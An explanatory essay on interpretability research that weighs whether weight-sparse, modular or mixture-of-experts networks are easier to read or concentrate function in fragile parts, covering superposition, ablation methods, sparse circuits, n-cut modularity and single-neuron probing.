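# Does sparse or modular structure make neural networks easier to interpret, or concentrate function in fragile parts?

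## What sparse, modular, concentrated and fragile mean

A neural network consists of simple units, or neurons, joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number set during training. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of that connection, adds up the products and passes on a result, called its activation. Large models have billions of weights, and interpretability is the field that tries to work out what they do. Some researchers train networks with few connections, or with separate modules, because such networks seem easier to understand. Others warn that when a function depends on a few important parts, the network loses that function if it loses one of them.

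Sparse or modular structure could make a neural network easier to interpret and also concentrate its function in fragile parts, since interpretability and fragility are different properties. But the two claims are hard to compare, partly because researchers use "sparse" to mean at least four things.

### Kinds of sparsity

Weight sparsity means that most of a network's weights are exactly zero, so each unit has few connections. If a layer joins 1,000 units to 1,000 others and 999 in every 1,000 of its weights are zero, each receiving unit keeps one incoming connection on average. About 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest language models that Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025).

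Activation sparsity means that only a few units are active on any one input. A layer could use all of its one million weights and still have only 50 of its 1,000 units active on one sentence, and a different 50 on the next. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations change with each input. A network can have either kind of sparsity without the other. Gao and colleagues imposed both, but they limited activations much less strictly, leaving about 1 in 4 nonzero.

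Routing sparsity applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which some layers contain many sub-networks called experts. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a small network called the router scores the experts. The model runs only the few with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, define routing sparsity as the number of experts run divided by the number available, so a smaller number means sparser routing. Mixtral-8x7B runs two of its eight experts per token, which gives a value of 0.25, and the value for Qwen3-30B-A3B is about 0.06.

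A mixture of experts still has many connections, even though it uses only some of its experts on each token. An expert that is unused on one token keeps its full set of weights, and the router will select it for another. Gao and colleagues point out that almost all the weights in such a model are nonzero, which makes it weight-dense in their terms. So results about weight-sparse models don't carry over to mixtures of experts, or vice versa, without a separate argument.

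The fourth kind, feature sparsity, describes the data and not the network. It comes up below, with superposition.

### Modularity

A network is modular when it divides into groups of units with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) defines "clusterability" in essentially this way. For example, a network of eight units is modular if the units form two groups of four, with weights near 1 inside each group and near 0.01 between the groups, even though none of the weights is zero. A network with very few connections has no clear modules if those connections run between units at random.

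Modularity is a matter of degree and has to be judged against a baseline. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) compared each trained network with 320 copies of itself with the weights shuffled within each layer. After pruning, which deletes weights from a network, the networks often divided more cleanly than all of their shuffled copies. Trained networks were still "rather monolithic in an absolute sense", so a network can be more modular than chance and yet too interconnected to separate into parts by hand.

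Designers can also build modules in from the start. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of interpretability methods, distinguishes "hard" modularity, where the architecture has separate branches, from a "softer" form, where units in different modules connect but compete for access to information. Mixture of experts is the most common explicitly modular design, according to the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026). But separate parts don't necessarily each have one identifiable function. The same survey cautions that developers typically tune the routing to spread work evenly over the experts, not to give each expert a meaning.

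### Superposition and polysemantic units

Networks without special structure are hard to interpret partly because their units are often polysemantic, meaning that one unit responds to several unrelated concepts. A monosemantic unit responds to only one. The leading explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so features share units and interfere with each other. A feature here is roughly a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is inside quotation marks".

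*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed the effect in a small network trained to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were present in most inputs, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

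Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31. When one feature is fully present, a readout along either neighbouring direction therefore picks up interference, a false signal of about 0.31 for a feature that isn't there. This does little harm if two features rarely occur together and the network can filter out weak signals. With more dimensions, a network can represent many more features with little interference, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

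Feature sparsity, where each feature is absent from most inputs, encourages superposition and makes units harder to read, whereas weight sparsity is supposed to do the opposite. Elhage and colleagues also report preliminary evidence linking superposition to adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to cause errors, so interference may affect fragility as well as interpretability.

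Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) distinguish superposition from polysemantic units in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*. For example, one feature might raise two units equally, while a second raises one unit and lowers the other by the same amount. The two directions are perpendicular, so there is no interference and no superposition, yet each unit responds to both features. The distinction matters when comparing results because Chaudhari and colleagues call a model "more monosemantic" when it shows less superposition, whereas Herbst and colleagues test how well single neurons pick out single concepts.

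### Circuits, loss and ablation

A circuit is the subset of units and connections said to carry out one behaviour, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. Gao and colleagues define the nodes of a circuit as individual neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to the model's shared running state, and the edges as the nonzero weights between nodes. One neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges. A proposed circuit is a hypothesis, and its faithfulness is how well it describes what the full model computes.

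Testing that hypothesis requires a score, which for language models is usually cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1, and 0.69 when it is one half. For each task, Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 0.86 for the correct token.

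Ablation removes a part by replacing its value with something else, and the part's importance is how much the loss then rises:

importance of a part = loss with the part ablated − loss of the full model

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use a formula of this form but score the ablated model against the full model's predictions rather than the correct answers. Importance also depends on the task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes that the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

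There's no neutral way to remove a part of a network, because the rest of the network still needs a number as input in its place. Researchers commonly replace the part's value with zero, its average value, or its value on another input. Suppose a unit has the value 10 when the answer is "yes" and 8 when it is "no", with both answers equally common.

- Setting the unit to zero gives later layers a number that they never met in training. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) puts it, zero is "an arbitrary value to the model".
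- Setting it to its average, 9, withholds the answer. The average depends on the inputs chosen, however: Gao and colleagues take it over the whole pretraining distribution, while *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* takes it over altered inputs from the task under study.
- Copying its value from another input gives a realistic number, 8 or 10, which is wrong half the time.

Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage: deletion removes information the model needed, and spoofing feeds it misleading information. Only the damage from deletion reflects the loss of the component itself. To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement value that harms the model least. They tested it on a task where GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, must identify which of two named people receives an object. For the median component, the best constant caused 11% as much damage as zero, 33%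 as much as the average, and 18% as much as a value from another input. On that task, most of the importance measured by the standard methods was therefore an artefact of the replacement value.

The choice of replacement affects some measurements more than others. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, identified the components behind individual predictions in a model built on GPT-2 small's architecture. Removing those components changed the prediction in 81% of cases when they were replaced with zeros, 74% with averages, and 75% with values from another input. Keeping only those components and replacing everything else preserved the original prediction in 33%, 5% and 3% of cases, respectively. The replacement method therefore made little difference to whether a circuit appeared necessary, but a claim that the circuit was sufficient could look about ten times better with zeros than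 with values from another input.

### Concentration and fragility

Concentration is how unevenly importance is spread over a network's parts. It is lowest when all parts matter equally and highest when only one matters. It can be measured on a given task without the network failing. High concentration doesn't guarantee that the important parts are easy to interpret. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) studied sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations as a longer list of mostly inactive features, and found that the dominant features tended to be less monosemantic than the others.

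Fragility is how much a network's performance falls under a particular disturbance, so the term has a definite meaning only when the disturbance is specified. It is useful to distinguish at least three kinds: random removal of weights or units, deliberate removal of the most important part, and changes to the inputs.

Oskin's measurements show that a prediction can be fragile to targeted removal of components but robust to random removal. The model has about 46,000 components by Oskin's way of counting. For a typical prediction, removing a particular thirteen changes the answer, while removing thirteen at random does not. Fragility to altered inputs is different, because an altered input can cause an error while every component is intact and working as usual.

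### One weight or ten

For example, a network could copy a number x to its output through one weight of 1, or through ten weights of 0.1 whose contributions add up to x. The two versions behave identically when undamaged.

Deleting the most important weight removes all of the first network's output but only a tenth of the second's. If each version is instead part of a larger network of 1,000 weights, where the other weights have nothing to do with copying, and one weight is deleted at random, the first version loses all its output in an average of 1 in 1,000 trials, and the second loses a tenth in 1 in 100. The average loss of output is 0.1% for both, but the first version has a worse worst case. It therefore also does worse on any score that punishes large errors more than proportionally. Its average squared error, for example, is ten times higher.

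Altering the input separates them not at all. If someone changes x from 1 to 1.2, both networks output 1.2.

The effect of losing weights also depends on the task. If a later step only needs to know whether x is positive or negative, the second network still gives the right answer after losing any nine of its ten weights. This is called redundancy, which means that several parts can do the same job, so losing one has little effect.

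The first version, however, is easier to understand, because there is only one weight to find and deleting it confirms at once what it does. The second version requires finding ten. A researcher who deletes weights one at a time and counts only those whose deletion changes the output by more than, say, a fifth would find nothing and might conclude that the network has no copying mechanism.

The same structure can look easy to interpret or dangerously fragile. Gao and colleagues report that deleting the few nodes in one of their circuits severely harms the model's performance on that circuit's task, and they offer this as evidence that they found the right nodes. An engineer worried about single points of failure could cite the same result as a warning.

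## The case that sparse weights make a model readable

Gao and colleagues make the fullest case that sparsity makes networks easier to interpret in their paper on weight-sparse language models, which the International Conference on Machine Learning accepted for 2026. Their argument starts from superposition, the idea that a dense network squeezes the features of a much larger, sparsely connected network into too few units. If so, training the larger network directly might be easier than unpacking the dense one afterwards. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plain-language account of the same work, describes this as a bet that a network with many more neurons, but only a few dozen connections for each, may be simpler to understand.

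### Why few connections should help

The argument is that a model needs more weights to use a concept when it spreads that concept out. A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, keeps a running list of numbers for each token, and every layer reads from that list and adds to it. Each place in the list is called a residual channel. Suppose a model records that the text is inside a string, and ten neurons in later layers use that fact. Those neurons need ten weights in total to read it if the model stores it in one channel, but 500 if the model spreads it over fifty.

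A dense model has the extra 490 weights anyway, because every neuron connects to every channel. Under a tight limit on nonzero weights, using them leaves 490 fewer for everything else. Training should therefore favour keeping each concept in few channels and using no more neurons for it than necessary. A behaviour would then involve only a handful of parts, which a person could trace.

The limit doesn't rule out superposition in a model with too few channels, so the argument holds only if the network is wide as well as sparse.

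### Training the models and finding the circuits

Gao and colleagues trained models similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the weights with the largest magnitudes in every matrix and set the rest to zero. The optimiser still updated every weight, so a zeroed weight could return if a later update made it large enough. Training began with all weights allowed to be nonzero. The number allowed then fell steadily, usually over the first half of training, until about 1 weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

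The model has one dense component, a table of how likely each token is to follow any given token. The table is easy to interpret, and because it stores common pairs, the sparse weights don't have to.

They then wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of code. In one, a variable starts out as either a set or a string, and many lines later the model must pick the operation that suits it. To find the circuit for a task, they attached a switch to every node. Turning a switch off freezes the node at its average value. An optimisation procedure adjusted the switches to reduce the task loss and the number of active nodes together, and a final search picked the number of nodes that just met the target loss of 0.15. (A small change to a switch usually has no effect, which leaves the optimiser nothing to follow, so the procedure substituted the slope of a smooth curve.)

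The same switch settings must work for every prompt in the task and every position in the text. This makes a circuit a stronger claim than an explanation fitted to a single prompt, and Gao and colleagues stress that their circuits are global in this sense. They made one correction after pruning, rescaling and shifting the model's final scores because pruned models were often badly calibrated. They say it's unclear whether this is principled.

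### Smaller circuits, and wider models

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with the same pretraining loss and found that the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller at every target loss they chose. Matching the pretraining loss matters because a weaker model could have simpler circuits just by doing less. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) also found smaller circuits on most of a different set of tasks, but doubted that the pruned circuits describe what the full models compute.

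Circuit size here means the number of edges, so part of the reduction follows automatically from sparsity. In a dense layer, 100 edges connect ten nodes to ten others, while a sparse layer might have only a handful. Researchers still have fewer connections to trace, but a 16-fold drop in edges doesn't show that the sparse model uses 16 times fewer nodes.

Widening the model had the effect that the argument predicts. With the total number of weights fixed, allowing fewer nonzero weights made circuits smaller but made the model worse at predicting code. With the number of nonzero weights fixed, widening the model made circuits smaller and the model better at predicting code. Suppose a layer connects 1,000 units to 1,000 others through 10,000 nonzero weights, an average of ten per receiving unit. If both sides double in width and the number of nonzero weights stays the same, each receiving unit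 is simpler because it averages only five connections, and the layer is more flexible because those weights can go in any of 4 million positions instead of 1 million.

Longer training lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger. The advantage of greater sparsity also depends on the measure. Gao and colleagues tried replacing each node's output with one of two values, on or off. If a circuit still works after this change, an explanation of it can ignore how strongly each node responds. On this test, models of a given total size generally did better with more nonzero weights, though the results were very noisy.

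### Closing a string

Since size is only a proxy, Gao and colleagues also worked out three circuits by hand, which took a researcher about a day each. They chose these circuits because they looked simple, so these are best cases.

The clearest circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, determines whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. It depends on an attention head, the component that lets a token receive information from earlier tokens. The current token supplies a query, and each earlier token supplies a key and a value. The head adds up the values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys better match the query.

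The circuit works in two steps:

1. In the first layer, two neurons turn the opening mark into two signals. One channel is positive for either kind of mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. At the end of the string, it attends to the opening mark, passes over the words in between, and copies a positive or negative number to the current position. That number raises the probability of the matching mark.

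The query seemed not to depend on the text. To check, the researchers fixed it at one value across the whole pretraining distribution. The loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero, so a constant accounts for about four fifths of the query's contribution to reducing the loss.

This circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that its main components have. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that someone could understand the circuit from the weights alone, without knowing the task in advance. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* gives some support to this idea, reporting that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be interpreted individually.

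### Counting brackets

The second circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. One value channel is active on each opening bracket. An attention head with a query close to zero gives every earlier token equal weight, so its output is the average of that channel over the text so far. A second head signals "two brackets" only if this average exceeds a threshold.

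Averaging is an unreliable way to count brackets because the result depends on the length of the text. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.1 in 20 tokens, but 0.02 in 100. A model that works like this should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and a flat list for a nested one if an earlier comment contains a stray opening bracket. Gao and colleagues tested both cases, and the model made both mistakes. The long-list failure also occurred in the complete model, and tracked the fall in the averaged signal.

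This is better evidence of understanding than a small edge count, because the researchers used the mechanism to predict specific errors, and those predictions could have been wrong.

According to a revised version of the paper, similarly capable dense models also fail on long lists. This suggests that the sparse weights don't cause this fragility to altered inputs. It is weaker evidence that the dense models also count by averaging, because they could fail for another reason, such as having seen few long nested lists in training.

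The bracket circuit is also more complicated than its summary suggests. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the components left out of the summary add another 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task.

The parts they left out included a second attention layer that wrote nearly the same depth signal into the same channel as the first. Setting its output to zero raised the pretraining loss by 0.004 per token, but replacing it with a scaled copy of the first layer's signal raised the loss by only 0.0007. The sparse model held duplicate information, but later layers depended on the combined strength of the two signals, so removing one did more harm when the other wasn't rescaled to make up for it. Finding duplicate signals in a network therefore doesn't show that it can lose one safely.

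In the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, one attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it. A later head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. The researchers consider this explanation partial.

### Deleting the circuit

A circuit that performs a task by itself might still be only one of several ways the model can do that task. To test this, Gao and colleagues ablated the circuit's nodes and left the rest of the network intact. Performance on the task collapsed. Removing larger and more accurate circuits did slightly more damage.

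They present this as evidence that the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient, but a single point of failure would produce the same result. The test has two gaps as a measure of fragility.

The first is the lack of a dense baseline. Neither the paper's description of the test nor the caption of the plot in its appendix mentions a dense model. Deleting a dense model's whole circuit would presumably ruin its performance too, since the circuit is by definition the set of parts that can perform the task. Fragility depends on how many parts have to be removed before the model fails, so a fair test would remove the same number or share of nodes from the sparse and dense models.

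The test also removes the whole circuit at once, so the result would look the same whether one node accounted for nearly all of the function or every node mattered equally. It shows that the function is somewhere in that small set of nodes, but it doesn't measure how much damage the loss of one random node would do.

Gao and colleagues also acknowledge limits to their evidence for faithfulness. Causal scrubbing, a stricter test, would replace a supposedly irrelevant node with any value it takes on real data, not just its average. In early experiments, they found this test much harder to pass. Causal scrubbing also requires that two values with the same claimed meaning be interchangeable, and the team's circuits meet that condition on only some tasks.

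### What it costs

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. This is partly because modern chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form blocks. Gao and colleagues note that an Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second in the units built for dense multiplication, but only about 60 trillion in its other units. Some neurons also stop responding to any input during training, which wastes capacity. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues think these models can never match dense ones in hardware efficiency and are unlikely ever to reach frontier capability.

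Despite this trade-off, the models are only partly readable. In the circuits for more complex tasks, concepts are still spread across several nodes that also do other jobs, though much less than in dense models. The models are also small. Keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still an unsolved problem, and the researchers aim to use the method to build a series of models up to the level of GPT-3, which dates from 2020. They also expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, perhaps too large to understand without automated tools.

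So the method can't be applied directly to the models people most want to understand. Its value for those models depends on whether dense networks contain similar circuits. Gao and colleagues found some indirect evidence that sparse and dense models behave alike. The token-by-token losses of a sparse and a dense model had a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.94 for two dense models trained from different random starting points. But two models can have similar losses on the same tokens and still use different mechanisms.

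### Bridges to a dense model

A more direct approach is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and translate between them with maps that Gao and colleagues call bridges. Before each attention or neuron layer, one map converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another does the reverse. Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards matching the dense model's own predictions when one model starts the computation and the other finishes it.

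If the bridges work, a researcher can find a meaningful channel in the sparse model, change it, and translate the change to the dense model. The team tested this on a four-layer dense model. They gave it a string that opened with a double quotation mark, set the sparse model's quote-type channel to the value for a single mark, and translated the change. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. Editing a channel that encodes whether a line of code should end in a colon also raised the probability of a colon, but less steeply.

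These are two hand-picked channels in one small model, and the researchers claim only partial success. Bridges also still require someone to train the sparse partner. To reduce this extra training, the researchers suggest limiting it to a narrow and important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal.

### Factoring existing weights

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a sparse model at all. They take a weight matrix W from a finished dense model and approximate it as the product of two sparse matrices:

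W ≈ AB

Replacing the matrix with the product of A and B puts a layer of new units between its inputs and outputs. Each unit reads from a few inputs, through one column of A, and writes to a few outputs, through one row of B. The procedure limits the total number of nonzero entries in A and B, and searches for the pair that best reproduces the matrix's outputs on a sample of real activations. For example, if the matrix is 1,000 by 1,000, and A and B share 250,000 nonzero entries across 1,000 new units, each unit has 250 connections on average. In an ordinary factorisation with the same number of units, each would have 2,000.

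They then searched for circuits among the new units on four standard tasks, including the one in which a model must identify who receives an object. They ranked the units by estimated effect on the task, kept the highest-ranked ones and set the rest to their averages. To test whether the highest-ranked units were necessary, they also set those to their averages and kept the rest. When they replaced a single matrix in GPT-2 small, their circuits needed far fewer edges than those of two rival methods to reach the same scores. The factorisation needed a few thousand tokens of text to become accurate, while the rival methods needed about a million. Their circuits again needed fewer edges when they replaced one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters.

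As a control, they factored the same GPT-2 matrix exactly into dense parts, and those circuits needed more edges. They conclude that the benefit comes from sparse connections, not from factoring itself. But counting edges inherently favours sparse units, as it does in the comparison between sparse and dense models.

The closest comparison with sparse training comes from an experiment in which Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and neuron matrices in GPT-2 small with sparse ones. The errors from these replacements accumulated, giving a loss of 3.90. Retraining the nonzero values lowered the loss to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of a model they trained to be sparse from the start with the same number of nonzero weights. Their method used 20.6 million tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for the sparse training, although the first figure excludes GPT-2's original training.

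On two of the four tasks, deleting the selected parts of the sparsely trained model barely lowered its score or even raised it, whereas Gao and colleagues report a collapse. Other parts of the model may have been able to do the same job, the ranking may have picked the wrong parts, or the model may never have been good at those tasks. The model was also far less sparse than theirs, with about a third of its weights nonzero and no limit on its activations. Still, the result shows that training with sparse weights doesn't guarantee small circuits that are necessary for a task.

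Yan and colleagues warn that a matrix can have many different sparse factorisations, so the units they find are neither unique nor necessarily independent of each other. In one attention head of GPT-2 small, their factored version closely reproduced the original attention pattern. Removing one of the new units sent most of the attention to the first token and changed one attention probability by as much as 0.78. They had picked this unit as a strong candidate, so it isn't typical. The original model had no such unit and performed the same function through a dense matrix. How concentrated a function looks therefore depends partly on the units a researcher chooses to describe it with, although the effect of damaging the actual weights does not.

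## The case that modules and experts make a model readable

Sparse weights leave fewer connections to trace, while modules could let a researcher study one part of the network and ignore most of the rest. A network of 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs of units that might interact. If it divides into ten groups of 100 that barely affect each other, only the 49,500 pairs within the groups matter much.

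Dividing a network into groups makes it easier to interpret only if the links between groups are weak enough to ignore and each group does a job that a person can describe. Measuring the strength of the links is much easier than measuring whether each group has such a job, and most of the disagreement is about the jobs.

### Measuring how well a network divides

Filan, Casper and colleagues, in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treat a network as a graph in which the strength of each connection is the absolute value of its weight. They divide the neurons into groups X₁ to Xₖ and compute the normalised cut, or n-cut:

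n-cut = W(X₁)/vol(X₁) + … + W(Xₖ)/vol(Xₖ)

W(X) is the total strength of the connections that leave group X. Vol(X) adds up the strengths of all the connections at each neuron in X, so a connection inside the group counts twice. Each term is therefore the share of a group's connection strength that runs to other groups, and a lower n-cut means a more modular network.

For example, suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, and two outputs, c and d. The weights from a to c and from b to d are 1, and the weights from a to d and from b to c are 0.1. Grouping a with c and b with d cuts only the two weak connections. Each group has W = 0.2 and vol = 2.2, so the n-cut is 0.18. Grouping a with d and b with c gives an n-cut of 1.82. If all four weights were equal, either grouping would give 1.

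Checking every possible grouping of a large network would take far too long, so the researchers use spectral clustering, a standard approximation. The score ignores the signs of the weights and the network's activations, so it describes the wiring but not what any group computes.

### Pruning and dropout

*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular*, an earlier version of this work, reports n-cuts for small image classifiers divided into four groups. Untrained networks had n-cuts between 2.3 and 2.45. After training on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and pruning 90% of the weights, the average was 2.00, slightly below the 2.04 for copies with shuffled weights. About half of each group's connection strength still ran to other groups.

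Dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, made a larger difference. It lowered the average n-cut on MNIST to 1.84. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of photographs, 9 in 10 pruned networks trained with dropout were more modular than all their shuffled copies, compared with 1 in 10 trained without it. One might expect dropout to make networks less modular, since a neuron whose inputs are unreliable should spread its weight over many of them.

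Dropout trains a network to work with units missing, so modular wiring isn't a reliable sign that a network depends on a few irreplaceable units. But the n-cut doesn't measure how well a network works after it is damaged.

The results were mixed for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. In small networks, pruning didn't increase modularity relative to shuffled copies. A mid-sized network trained on CIFAR-10 was generally more modular than its shuffled copies only with both pruning and dropout. Large networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, were reliably more modular than 99 of 100 shuffled copies.

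Filan and colleagues also tried to make networks more modular. One method assigns each neuron a random tag before training, then weakens connections between different tags and strengthens those within a tag. With two tags, for example, it might multiply connections between tags by 0.5 and those within a tag by 1.5, which keeps the average strength the same. Another adds a penalty during training that falls as the network gets closer to splitting into separate pieces. In simple fully connected networks, both methods increased modularity with little loss of accuracy.

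### Whether groups in the wiring have separate jobs

Filan and colleagues suspected that groups form when parts of a network compute different things independently. They tested this with images of two digits side by side. In one dataset the digits matched, and the network had to name the digit. In the other the digits were chosen independently, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so processing each half separately would help. The networks that learned sums were more modular relative to their shuffled copies, but their n-cuts were no lower.

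*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* reports an experiment that is harder to square with this idea. Networks had to memorise random labels for 3,000 images of random noise. Those that succeeded had an average n-cut of 1.88 after pruning, the same as networks that had learned to classify clothing. All the networks that memorised the labels were more modular than all their shuffled copies, but most of those that failed were not. Modularity therefore seems to come from learning, but random labels have no obvious sub-tasks, so a group of neurons in such a network needn't have a function that anyone could name.

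Researchers have to look at what neurons do to test whether groups of them have separate jobs. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) looks for functional modules by learning masks over a network's weights. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hod, Filan and colleagues group neurons by the network's wiring, then score each group on importance (how crucial its neurons are to performance) and coherence (how consistently its neurons respond to features of the input). They conclude that dividing a network this way can reveal specialised groups, and that their scores can screen for groups a person could understand. The scores don't identify what each group does, so someone still has to work that out.

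### Training modules that are visible to the eye

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing Is Believing*, noticed that ordinary training gives a network no reason to keep related neurons together. Rearranging the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, changes neither the loss nor the usual penalties on weights. In a brain, by contrast, a longer connection takes up more space and energy. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, gives each neuron a position and charges for wiring:

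total loss = prediction loss + λ × (sum over all connections of length × |weight|)

The method adds a similar penalty for biases, the constants that neurons add to their inputs. λ sets how much wiring matters compared with accuracy. A connection's length is its horizontal plus vertical distance. If two layers are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.5 adds 0.05 to the penalty when it joins a neuron to the one directly above, but 0.55 when the neurons are also 1 unit apart sideways. If sideways distance were ignored, this would be a standard penalty that encourages sparse weights but not modules.

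Gradual training can get stuck with long connections that no small change to the weights would remove. So the method regularly swaps the positions of neurons in a layer whenever this shortens the wiring. A swap doesn't affect the network's output.

The resulting networks are sparse enough to draw. When two outputs depended on different pairs of inputs, the network split into two parts, one for each output. When the task was to compute the distance between two points, one layer kept a single active neuron, whose value closely tracked the squared distance. Liu and colleagues describe the loss in performance as modest or nonexistent. Accuracy on MNIST fell only from 98.5% to 98.0%, but the error on the distance formula rose about elevenfold, from 0.00012 to 0.0013.

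These modules aren't always separate in function. A network that learned to add two numbers modulo 59 (taking the remainder after dividing the sum by 59) formed three parallel modules. Removing any one cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, so each module probably supplies information that the others lack. Liu and colleagues compare the arrangement to majority voting for error correction, but such a system should survive the loss of one voter. A reader can see the three modules at a glance, but can't explain an answer without working out how the modules combine.

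Judging modules by eye also limits the method to small networks. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the distance penalty to reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and reward. It also adds methods for extracting modules from the trained network and describing what they do.

### Experts and superposition in toy models

A mixture of experts is divided into separate parts from the start. Routing should also reduce superposition, since two features can't interfere if the experts that handle them never run together.

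Chaudhari and colleagues tested this by adding experts to the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. Each model had to compress 100 features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. The dense model had 20 dimensions, and the others divided the same number among 4, 10 or 20 experts. Researchers can measure superposition in these models as the number of features stored per dimension, and a value above 1 means that features share dimensions. Superposition was highest in the dense model and decreased as the number of experts rose.

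Part of the gain came from representing fewer features. The mixtures tended to represent no more than about one feature per dimension, while the dense model used superposition to represent more, and so reconstructed its inputs better at every level of feature sparsity. The gap in reconstruction narrowed as the number of experts grew. This experiment therefore doesn't fully support the paper's suggestion that mixtures can be more interpretable "without sacrificing performance".

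The experiment also doesn't isolate routing sparsity, which Chaudhari and colleagues present as the cause. The three mixtures ran 1 of 4, 2 of 10 and 5 of 20 experts on each input, so the active fraction stayed between a fifth and a quarter while the number and size of the experts changed. Other experiments in the paper varied this fraction, and sparser routing went with less superposition, but each expert stayed the same size, so adding experts also increased the model's total capacity.

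Less superposition doesn't guarantee that each expert specializes cleanly. In a further test with 1,000 experts and standard random starting weights, 461 had no feature that they represented without interference. That number fell to 335 when the researchers initialized the router to send each expert its own set of features.

### Probing single neurons in large models

Herbst and colleagues looked for the same effect in real language models. They compared six dense models with six mixtures of experts on 58 concepts, such as whether a token is a verb, part of a numerator or inside a function definition. Their method, k-sparse probing, tests how many neurons it takes to detect a concept:

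1. Collect 5,000 tokens, half with the concept and half without, and record how strongly each neuron responds.
2. Rank the neurons by the difference between their average responses to the two halves, and keep the top k.
3. Train a simple classifier on those k neurons with three quarters of the tokens, and test it on the rest.

The score is F1, which is close to 1 only if the classifier finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. If a classifier using one neuron scores as well as one using 64, that neuron carries the concept by itself. If the score is low with one neuron (k = 1) and rises as k grows, the concept is spread over many neurons.

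Experts scored higher than dense layers, and the gap was widest at k = 1, where experts' scores were often near perfect. Model size didn't seem to explain this. OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture with 7 billion weights that uses about 1 billion per token, scored clearly higher than OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family that uses all 7 billion. Mixtral-8x7B, which has the least sparse routing of the six mixtures, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has some of the sparsest. Herbst and colleagues conclude that the industry's move towards sparser routing is also making models more monosemantic.

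### How the comparison could favour experts

Two choices in the method could produce much of this gap without any difference in how monosemantic the neurons are.

For each concept, the researchers report only the best layer of a dense model, but the best single expert of a mixture. At k = 1, OLMo-7B's score is therefore the highest of 32, one neuron from each layer, while OLMoE's is the highest of 1,024, one neuron from each of the 64 experts in each of 16 layers. If all these neurons had the same true score and the measured scores varied at random with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of 32 would be about 0.04 too high on average, and the best of 1,024 about 0.065 too high. Some of OLMoE's advantage may be real, since more varied parts could include a better detector, but that advantage would describe the model's best neuron, not a typical one.

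This could also explain the trend with routing sparsity. Mixtral has 256 experts in total and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144, so the model with sparser routing also gets 24 times as many attempts. Mixtral differs in other ways too, such as having far more neurons in each expert.

The researchers also test each expert only on the tokens that the router sends to it. Suppose a neuron responds to numerals and the names of months. If its expert receives mostly mathematics, months rarely appear in the test, and the neuron looks like a clean detector of numerals. This choice is defensible because months rarely reach the neuron when the model is in use either, but a reader then has to understand the router before the neuron.

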